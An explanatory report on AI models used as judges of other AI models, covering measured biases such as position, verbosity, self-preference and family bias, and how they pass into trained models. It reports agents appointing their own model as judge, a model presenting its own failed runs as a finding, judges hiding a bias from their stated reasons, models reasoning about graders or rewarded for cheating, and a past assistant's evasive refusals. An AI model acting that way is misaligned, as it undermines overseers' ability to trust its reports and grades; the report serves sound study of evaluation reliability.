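# AI models as judges of other AI models: how the judges' biases pass to later models

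## How AI models came to grade other AI models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that produce text after training on a very large body of writing. Developers need to know how good a model's answers are to improve it and compare it with its rivals, and most open-ended questions have no answer key. People can rate the answers, but they are slow and expensive, so since about 2022 developers have given much of the work to language models. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". It scores, compares or checks another model's output or its own.

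AI judges make systematic errors, and developers train other models on those judges' verdicts. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, a model trained on its verdicts may learn to write long answers, and may also score them higher when it grades a later model.

### What a judge does

Suppose someone asks two models why ice floats on water. One replies that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. The other replies that ice floats because it is cold.

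Suppose an AI judge is grading two answers to the question of why ice floats, one that explains it by density and one that explains it by cold. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads the question and both answers, then picks the better one, which should be the density answer, or declares a tie. With a single score, the judge reads one answer at a time and gives it a number, perhaps 8 out of 10 for density and 2 for cold. With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion on a list as met or not met. If the list asks for a mention of density, a statement that water expands on freezing, and an everyday example, the better answer meets two of the three criteria.

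Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that when a judge compares models in pairs, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and the scores tend to drift when the developer changes the judge. A variant called reference-guided grading gives the judge a reference solution to work from.

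Many judges are general-purpose chatbots with written instructions. *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus among the models that researchers have trained or adapted specifically for judging. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes a closely related type, the reward model, which scores each answer independently. The answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one.

### How a verdict gets into a model

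Developers use AI judges to score benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models), choose training data, provide rewards in reinforcement learning, and audit new models for safety. A biased verdict in a benchmark or audit misleads people about the model, but one in training changes the model itself, in a way that depends on the training method.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model questions with good answers and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. A judge influences the model by selecting the examples. A developer might generate a million candidate answers, have a judge score them and train the model on the top tenth. Answers that the judge scores highly for bad reasons are then over-represented in the training examples.

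In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Each answer gets a number, called the reward, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. For an arithmetic problem, a program can check the result and compute the reward. For an essay or a piece of advice, the reward often comes from a judge, or from a reward model trained on preference labels, each marking one of two answers as better.

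Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. For each labelled pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while discouraging large departures from the starting model. When a judge supplied the labels, the model learns directly from the judge's choices.

### Constitutional AI

Preference labels originally came from people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train the early chatbots, typically used tens of thousands of these labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model. They wanted to change the training objective without collecting new human labels each time, and they expected that people would eventually be unable to supervise everything a capable model does.

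The researchers limited human guidance on harm to about ten written principles, called the "constitution", and a few worked examples. In the supervised phase, a model answered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, often several times, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites. In the reinforcement learning phase, this fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model (a kind of reward model) on the combined data, and used its scores as the reward. Crowdworkers who compared the results found the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on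 human feedback alone.

Bai and colleagues also wanted to fix a fault that human graders had introduced. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The researchers traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The crowdworkers' preference had thus passed into the trained model. A model that replaces them as grader brings its own preferences, and can apply them to more responses than any team of crowdworkers could grade. The researchers warned that automating supervision might obscure how decisions are made.

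### MT-Bench and its agreement figure

Six months later Zheng and colleagues measured how often an AI judge's verdicts match people's. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and the answers were judged by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and by 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. When both verdicts named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85 per cent of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. The figures fall to 66 and 63 per cent when the count includes ties and verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Random guessing would give 50 per cent without ties and 33 per cent with them.

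The 85 per cent is an average over easy and hard cases. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time when the two models were closely matched, and nearly 100 per cent when one was much better. In training, both answers usually come from the same model, as they did in Constitutional AI, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a judge's performance there. Agreement with people is also an imperfect test of correctness, because a bias shared by people and the judge would raise the figure.

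The same study named several biases, including position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed both answers to a judge, and then showed them again in reverse order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65.0 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2 per cent and Anthropic's Claude-v1 23.8 per cent. This was a hard test, because even people sometimes could not tell the two answers apart. As a remedy, the researchers had the judge compare each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

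Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer answer even when it is no better. In one test, researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version better 91.3 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7 per cent of the time.

A rubric can favour length even when the judge marks every criterion correctly, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives length-adjusted scores on HealthBench, a public test of answers to medical questions. On the version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The adjustment lowers the score of the older GPT-5.5, whose answers averaged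 3,818 characters, from 57.2 to 51.8.

Style bias is a judge's preference for a manner of writing, such as headings, a confident tone or a friendly opening, apart from what the answer contains. Zheng and colleagues did not test for it separately, but one of their training runs suggests why it matters. They fine-tuned a small open model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4's score for the model rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on a much larger set of conversations raised the MMLU result to 47.1, but GPT-4's score was almost the same, at 6.00. This does not prove bias, because manner is part of what makes a chatbot useful, but it does show that a model can score much higher with a judge while learning very little.

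The researchers could not determine whether judges favour their own answers, a tendency now called self-preference. They did find that in 14 of 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own solution first cut the failures to 6, though it often repeated the error in the answer it was grading. When it solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given that solution as a reference, it failed 3 times.

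### Telling bias from random error

A judge given the same question twice will sometimes change its verdict, because language models usually choose their words partly by chance. Mistakes that don't consistently favour one kind of answer are random error, and they largely cancel out over many verdicts. Judge bias is a systematic difference between a judge's verdicts and the correct ones, and collecting more verdicts does not remove it. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, longer answers will win about 6,000 of 10,000 such comparisons, and training on those verdicts will steadily push models towards longer answers.

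Checking whether a verdict is correct requires a standard, usually called ground truth, which can be the result of a program, a proof, careful human labels or a stand-in for these. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced CALM, a framework that measures most biases without ground truth. CALM makes a change that should not affect the verdict, such as adding an invented citation to the weaker answer, and records how often the verdict stays the same. They applied it to twelve biases and six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

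| Bias in CALM | What affects the verdict | Verdicts unchanged, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers | 56.6–83.2% |
| Verbosity | Extra length without extra quality | 88.4–97.7% |
| Compassion-fade | Well-known model names in place of anonymous ones | 83.5–87.7% |
| Bandwagon | A statement that most people prefer one answer | 61.0–79.1% |
| Distraction | An irrelevant detail | 71.3–87.8% |
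| Fallacy-oversight | Inattention to faulty reasoning behind a result | 91.7–98.5% |
| Authority | A citation, even a fake one | 66.2–86.5% |
| Sentiment | An emotional tone | 65.1–80.4% |
| Diversity | The supposed author's membership of a social group | 67.9–91.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | Whether the judge reasons step by step first | Different measure |
| Self-enhancement | The judge's own authorship of the answer | Different measure |
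| Refinement-aware | Knowledge that the answer is a revision | Different measure |

These percentages mix bias with random error. Ye and colleagues also repeated the comparisons with nothing changed, which makes it possible to separate the two. The judges gave the same verdict at least 97 per cent of the time on questions of fact, but only 85.6 to 92.5 per cent of the time on the preference data used to test most of the biases. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8 per cent of its verdicts when model names were shown and 85.6 per cent when nothing changed, so its apparent compassion-fade is no larger than its ordinary inconsistency. Claude 3.5 kept 91.5 per cent of its verdicts on a plain repeat but only 61.0 per cent when told that most people preferred one of the answers, although it resisted most of the other biases better than the other judges did. Developers have long since replaced all six judges,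 and the effects may differ in size in current models.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reduced the role of chance further by setting its judges always to choose the most probable next word. The researchers labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On pairs of short stories, the swap moved Claude-3-Haiku's rate of choosing the first story by 71 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate moved by 16 points on stories and 30 on factual explanations. Neither judge mentioned the dates in its written reasons. This suggests that people reading those reasons would miss much of the bias, although Zheng and colleagues had counted such reasons among the advantages of model judges because people can read them.

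### Judges in 2026

Laboratories' own documents show that the practice is now routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a safety audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model put the new model in a simulated situation, such as a user asking for help with fraud. Claude Mythos 5, the direct predecessor, then scored the new model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Mythos 5 was also one of the two investigators (the other was a variant of it), and at the end it reviewed a draft of the alignment chapter for fairness.

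Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed transcripts from reinforcement learning and flagged those in which the new model reasoned about how a grader would score it or was rewarded for cheating. Anthropic says the grader in such training may be a language model or a fixed rule, and that the training data included text generated by other models. For the alignment assessment, models generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and Anthropic's experts read hundreds by hand.

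The audit of the next release, Mythos 5.2, used the single-score format. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model privately thought it was being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, and 43 per cent of transcripts scored that high. A judge slightly too strict or too lenient around that threshold would change the published percentage.

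OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to better grading during reinforcement learning. It also cautions against comparing scores across its system cards, partly because the graders change between them.

### The loop from judge to judge

This report follows biases over rounds and generations. A round is one cycle in which a model answers, a judge grades, and the developer trains the model on the grades. A generation is a successor model trained using an earlier model's data or grades. One generation may go through many rounds.

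Suppose a developer trains model B on grades given by model A, and B later becomes the best judge available and grades the answers used to train model C. If A favours answers that open with a summary, B may learn to write more summaries. A's preference will reach C through B's grades only if B also favours summaries when it grades, and a model could learn to write them without learning to reward them. A preference can also pass on more directly, because developers sometimes train a later model on text that an earlier one wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a feedback loop of this kind, in which a rewarded turn of phrase reappeared in fine-tuning data.

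Discussions of this loop often run three claims together, and each calls for its own evidence:

- Judges are biased. Comparing verdicts with ground truth can establish this, and so can an irrelevant change that reliably moves the verdict.
- Trained models inherit the bias. Testing this takes a training experiment, in which one model learns from the biased judge and an otherwise identical model learns from unbiased grades.
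- The bias grows. Only measurements over several successive rounds or generations can show this, and the later values must be larger than the earlier ones.

A judge's bias could pass to a model at full strength without ever growing, or it could weaken slightly at each step until nobody could detect it.

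## Judges that favour their own answers

Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the judges they tested favoured their own answers, because a judge may choose its own answer when that answer is better. Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own output higher than equally good output from another model. To measure it, researchers need to know how good each answer is and how the judge rates answers of the same quality that it did not write.

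### Being right, being lenient and guessing

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's bias by taking the share of questions on which it votes for its own answer and subtracting the share on which its answer really was better. If a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions, votes for itself on 70 and really had the better answer on 60, its bias is 10 percentage points.

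That is a net figure. Perhaps the judge voted for 54 of its 60 better answers and also for 16 of its 40 worse ones. The bias is then the votes it did not earn minus the wins it failed to notice:

bias = (0.40 × 0.40) − (0.60 × 0.10) = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

A judge could often choose its own worse answers and still show no net bias if it also often rejected its own better ones. Researchers therefore look at the questions where the judge's own answer was worse. In the example, the judge chose its own answer on 16 of 40 such questions, or 40 per cent.

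Even 40 per cent may have nothing to do with authorship, because the judge could be equally lenient with every model's work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a judge that was far too lenient. The center tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans and advertising videos, and people decide whether a client would accept the work. It also built an AI judge to make that decision, tuned to match people's overall acceptance rate on four earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where people accepted 6.25 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, where people accepted 8.33 per cent. The judge cannot have produced both sets of work, so self-preference does not explain why it was too lenient with both.

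The judge may also be guessing. If it cannot tell which of two answers is right, it will choose its own worse answer about half the time. Guessing is more likely when the test includes only questions where the judge's own answer was worse, because the judge has already had trouble with those questions.

### From recognising its own text to preferring it

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked which one it had written and, separately, which one was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and tended to prefer its own summaries.

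The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With about 500 training examples, both models became more than 90 per cent accurate. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. For comparison, they trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary. They concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link from recognition to preference.

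Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a different explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). Using conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two answers, they tested whether a judge agreed with that choice more often when the preferred answer was its own than when it came from another model. GPT-4 showed a marked self-preference. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text word by word. Most of the judges they tested scored low-perplexity answers higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference even in a judge that never recognised its own work.

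The argument that recognition causes judges to prefer their own text rests on three findings: a judge can tell its own text from other text, training that improves this ability also strengthens the preference, and training on other tasks has no comparable effect. Its weakness is the assumption that the training changed only recognition. A model that learns to pick out its own summaries learns to attend to whatever is typical of them, perhaps a certain sentence length or way of opening. It could then give those features more weight when it grades, even if its grading doesn't depend on who wrote the text. Predictability could also explain both the recognition and the preference, since a model may find it easier to recognise text that it can easily predict, and may also prefer such text.

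*The Quiet Bundling* describes a test of whether naming the author of a piece of code changes the grade it gets. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, graded 25 short programs, each attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. The agents showed no meaningful tendency to grade code higher when the label named their own company. Some of the labels were false, and an agent that ignores the name might still respond to the style of code Claude really wrote. But the result counts against the simplest explanation of why judges favour their own answers, which is that they give work a higher grade because they believe it is theirs.

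The same experiments did find that agents favoured their own model when choosing a judge. When the researchers asked the agents to design an evaluation system for tasks such as contract arbitration, and left the choice of judge open, both agents almost always appointed their own model. Claude's choice depended heavily on the surrounding software. Inside Anthropic's command-line tool, which adds its own instructions, Claude appointed itself 92 per cent of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor. Without the tool, the same model did so 7 per cent of the time. A developer who lets an agent set up a grading system may therefore end up with a model grading its own work, whether or not that model favours its own answers when judging.

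### Votes for other models' wrong answers

Roytburg and colleagues dealt with leniency and guessing together by adding a control. Their procedure needs four things for each question: the judge's own answer, a better answer from a reference model, an answer from a stand-in model that is also worse than the reference, and ground truth to confirm which answers are worse. The judge first compares its own answer with the reference. It then compares the stand-in's answer with the same reference. The researchers record the probability that the judge gives to each vote, averaged over both orders of the answers to cancel position bias, and subtract:

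excess = P(judge picks its own answer over the reference) − P(judge picks the stand-in's answer over the reference)

They average this excess over all the questions where both answers should lose. They first average the judge's votes across stand-ins if several qualify for a question. A judge that is lenient to everyone, or that guesses on hard questions, should vote for both inferior answers at about the same rate, so the excess will be near zero. Any excess that remains is the extra support the judge gives its own answer.

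Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, shows how much difference the control makes. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to a chatbot, the model's own answer was inferior in 2,038 comparisons, and it voted for that answer 39.1 per cent of the time. It also voted for the stand-ins' inferior answers 32.3 per cent of the time. The excess is 6.8 points, about a sixth of the original figure. That is small but too large to put down to chance. (The paper's prose gives different numbers for this model, which do not match its full results.)

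The study applied this test to 16 models and repeated the set-ups of four earlier self-preference studies. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, an answer key or a program supplied the ground truth. For open-ended requests, the ground truth was the majority vote of three other language models, which may itself be biased.

On average, 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The paper's abstract can be read as saying that 89.6 per cent of the effect survives, but its introduction attributes that share to the judge's uncertainty, and the detailed results support the introduction. Excluding the repeat of the news-summary experiment, there are 50 combinations of judge and test, with an average relative drop of 89.6 per cent. In these, judges voted for their own inferior answers 38.8 per cent of the time on average, and 4.8 percentage points remained after the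 subtraction. With the news summaries included, this excess was significantly above zero in 28 of 54 combinations and at or below zero in 21.

The correction also changes which judges look most biased. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models come in several sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B). The results below are for AlpacaEval and all use the same reference model.

| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answers | Votes for stand-ins' inferior answers | Excess (points) |
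|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model is the most biased by the uncorrected measure, but it votes for everyone's inferior answers about half the time, as it would if it were guessing. The largest model in the table rejects nearly 90 per cent of the stand-ins' inferior answers, but accepts its own inferior answers about twice as often as theirs. The excess also grows with size on MMLU, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model, although the 72B model had only 50 wrong answers to test. The pattern is less consistent in other model families, but some of their larger models also show a large excess, such as 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU.

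This test cast doubt on the experiment of Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior news summaries about half the time, but they chose the stand-ins' inferior summaries 67 to 70 per cent of the time, so they favoured their own work less than other models' work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because there were between 59 and 173 cases for each judge and set of articles, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. Some of the stand-ins were also much newer than the judges, so their losing summaries may still have been better than the judges' own. The test did not repeat the fine-tuning, so it does not undermine the link between recognition and preference in the fine-tuned models, although the preference those models started with may not have been self-preference.

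The choice of stand-ins matters because two answers can both lose to a reference and still differ in quality. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their stand-ins had similar success rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. They also repeated the mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests under two stricter rules. The first allowed only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and the second allowed only the two stand-ins closest to the judge in overall accuracy. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 under either rule. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 4.4 points with all stand-ins, 13.5 with those that gave the same wrong answer, and 2.1 with the closest two. The effect remained for both judges, but its size for any single model is uncertain.

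A model that misreads a question when answering it may misread it again when grading, and so approve its own answer because it still believes it. If so, it should approve the same conclusion from anyone. The rule that the stand-in must have reached the same wrong answer controls for this, because any remaining preference is for how the judge itself argued or phrased the answer. Under this rule, Qwen2.5 32B had an excess of 11.8 points, almost the same as without it, so shared conclusions do not seem to account for its preference.

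Another result suggests that guessing explains much of what earlier studies measured. The researchers calculated how close each judge's votes on hard questions were to a coin toss. The judges were about as uncertain when comparing their own answers as when comparing a stand-in's, again with a correlation of 0.85.

### Self-preference with yes-or-no criteria

A rubric might seem to leave less room for self-preference, since the judge has only to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models that served both as authors and as judges. For each judge they took the criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge marked them as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from unrelated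 models:

ratio = (share of its own failed criteria that the judge marks as met) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it marks as met)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means that the judge overlooks its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family because the judge may favour those too. Dividing by it corrects for general leniency, but does not by itself correct for differences in how hard the failures are to spot.

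Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval gives instructions such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench sets programming problems, and each criterion is a test that the code must pass. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1. The researchers counted only two as clearly above 1 after allowing for chance. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but this was based on 7 mistakes among only 32 failed criteria, and the plausible range ran from 0.48 to 2.53.

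On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, by far the highest in the study. The error rates behind it make it easier to interpret.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% (115 of 578) | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% (253 of 853) | 16.6% | 1.78 |
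| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% (396 of 1,042) | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each overlook 38.0 per cent of their own failures. The ratio of this rate to the rate for other models' failures is nearly twelve times as high for GPT-5, but only because GPT-5 overlooks just 1.9 per cent of other models' failures. A judge that makes very few mistakes on other models' code will have a large ratio even if its treatment of its own code is unremarkable. Still, the gap between GPT-5's two rates is large.

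Pombal and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5's ratio is partly due to its failures being harder to see, as a strong programmer's mistakes tend to be subtler than a weak one's. About 65 per cent of GPT-5's failed tests were in code that the twelve judges as a group found hard to grade, compared with 19 per cent for the small model Gemma 3 4B. When they compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to about 14 for the hardest code that had enough cases to judge, and to 7.4 for easier code, with a wide margin of error.

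They also compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. This is close to the control Roytburg and colleagues used. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (209 tests, with a plausible range starting at 3.1) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (247 tests, with a range starting at 6.5). Difficulty therefore explains a good part of the original ratio of 20, but a substantial preference remains.

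A judge may favour its own answers because it repeats the misunderstandings behind them, rather than because it prefers its own work. If GPT-5 misunderstood what a problem required, it could approve its own code because it still misunderstands the problem. It could also reject another model's code that fails the same test, because that code contains a different mistake. The comparison on shared failed tests does not rule this out, since programs that fail the same tests may still contain different mistakes.

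Many HealthBench criteria are matters of opinion, such as whether a reply to a patient has a suitable tone. Since no program can check these, Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models as ground truth. GPT-5 wrongly marked 8.3 per cent of its own failed criteria as met, compared with 5.4 per cent for unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54. Several judges, including both Llama models and both Claude models, had ratios below 1, meaning they were slightly harsher on their own answers than on others'. The panel contained a model from every family tested, which probably makes the measured favour too small. When the researchers removed each judge's relatives from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

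Judges' bias towards their own answers also varied by subject. For criteria in conversations about communication, a judge's odds of wrongly favouring an answer were about 6.5 times as high when the answer was its own, relative to criteria with no listed theme. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1.1 to 38. For emergency referrals and global health, the figure was a little over 2. Criteria describing a fault, such as failing to warn the patient, raised the odds only slightly.

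On IFEval, judges favoured their own answers considerably more when they compared two answers side by side than when they used a rubric or gave a single score. Seeing the two answers together may make it easier for a judge to pick out its own.

Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce judges' bias towards their own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's IFEval ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high reasoning effort, even though its overall accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent. A judge can become more accurate on every model's answers and still improve least on its own. Roytburg and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they asked judges to reason before voting. The excess for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but for Qwen2.5 14B on a mathematics test it rose from slightly below zero to 18.4.

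These experiments also tested the two older explanations. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open models whether they had written each answer, then calculated the ratio separately for answers the models recognised and those they did not. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for recognised answers and 0.72 for the rest. The gap was smaller on HealthBench, at 1.01 against 0.78, and on IFEval the difference was within the margin of error. Recognition and preference seem to be correlated, at least for code. But the models may recognise their most typical answers and favour them because they are typical.

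To test whether predictability explained the effect, the researchers compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, while on IFEval it was 0.94. A preference for predictable text could therefore explain the small effect on IFEval, but not all of the effect on LiveCodeBench. The less predictable quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to give a useful figure.

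### Models' work compared with people's

Most of these experiments compare one model's answer with another's. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on tasks from its own work, where the alternative is work by its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch grades the output against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. The best models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average.

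Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a follow-up test, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. If a model rated its own output on such a task above better human work, someone relying on that rating could discard the better work.

Even so, a verdict of that kind would not show that the model favours its own work over another model's. A judge may prefer the way AI systems in general write or design, or it may be unable to see why the human version is better. In the earlier round of tests, models made mistakes that a judge could miss. When Hong and colleagues asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced one crammed with information, where a human designer had made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit set so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return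 an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A model that misses such a fault while working may well miss it again when grading. To distinguish self-preference from these other explanations, researchers would need to have the same judge compare the human work with equally flawed work from another model.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents doing freelance projects overrated their own results. It improved the work by adding a separate critic agent to inspect each result and send it back for revision. The separation may help even if both agents run on the same model, since the critic starts from the client's brief, without hours of prior work on the solution.

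### How large the effect is

Roytburg and colleagues controlled for how often judges choose other models' inferior answers. The remaining excess averages about 5 percentage points, roughly an eighth of the raw rate at which judges choose their own inferior answers. Many of the results near or below zero come from small models. For the larger judges with a clear effect, the excess is often between 7 and 20 points. Developers usually choose strong models as judges, so the average over all sizes probably understates the bias in practice. But the strongest judges in these studies write fewer inferior answers, so they have fewer chances to favour one.

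The effect on a final score depends on how often the model's own answers are wrong. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's code failed 337 of 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 as judge wrongly passed 128 of those 337. At its error rate for unrelated models, it would have passed about 6. The extra 122 passes would raise its score by only about 2 percentage points, from 94 to 96 per cent, if it graded everything else correctly. The change is small, even though the error rate was about 20 times as high for its own code, because GPT-5 failed so few tests.

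On HealthBench, GPT-5's ratio was only 1.5, but it scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the panel did, after Pombal and colleagues corrected for its general leniency or strictness. This measure also counts criteria that the judge wrongly marked as unmet in other models' answers, which the ratio leaves out. Part of the 4.6 points may reflect a fault in the panel, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5's answers 1.9 points higher than the panel did. Even the remaining 3 points or so could change the order of two closely matched models. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points, the most in the study.

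GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, are among the newest judges in these controlled comparisons, which do not include models from late 2026.

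## Judges that favour related models

Several experiments suggest that judges favour the answers of related models as well as their own, so a judge may favour its successor even though the new model writes different text. A model trained on a judge's text picks up the judge's tone and layout, and a judge that rewards those habits in its own answers will probably reward them in the trained model's answers too. Models from one developer may also resemble each other because they share a design, training data or a common ancestor. Such a group is called a model family, and the extra credit a judge gives its members is called family bias.

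Developers often have an existing model grade its replacement. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos 5 to score the behaviour of the release that followed it. If the judge scores related models too highly, the new model will look better or safer than it is.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied the favour a judge shows towards a "student", their term for a model trained on data from the judge or a related model. They count two models as related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other, or if they belong to the same family. Descent includes fine-tuning the older model and training a different model on the older one's output.

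The main experiment tested the closest relation, in which the judge was also the teacher, the model whose answers the student was trained on. The researchers had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned three copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions without chatbot training, because that training might already have included text from other models. They then paired students built on the same starting model, had both answer the same benchmark questions, and had each student's teacher judge which answers were better.

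The leakage score compares the two teachers' verdicts:

score = ½ × [(W₁ − A₁) ÷ A₁ + (W₂ − A₂) ÷ A₂]

W₁ is the first student's win rate when its own teacher judges. A₁ is the average of W₁ and that student's win rate when the other teacher judges. W₂ and A₂ are the corresponding figures for the second student.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1 per cent of comparisons. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8 per cent, and its own in the other 63.2 per cent. The averages are 45.95 per cent for GPT-4o's student and 54.05 per cent for Gemini's:

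score = ½ × [(55.1 − 45.95) ÷ 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) ÷ 54.05] = ½ × (0.199 + 0.169) = 0.184

The score is therefore 18.4 per cent. When two students are well matched, the score is close to the difference between a student's win rates under the two judges, which here is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points. Both judges read the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students cannot produce the score on its own.

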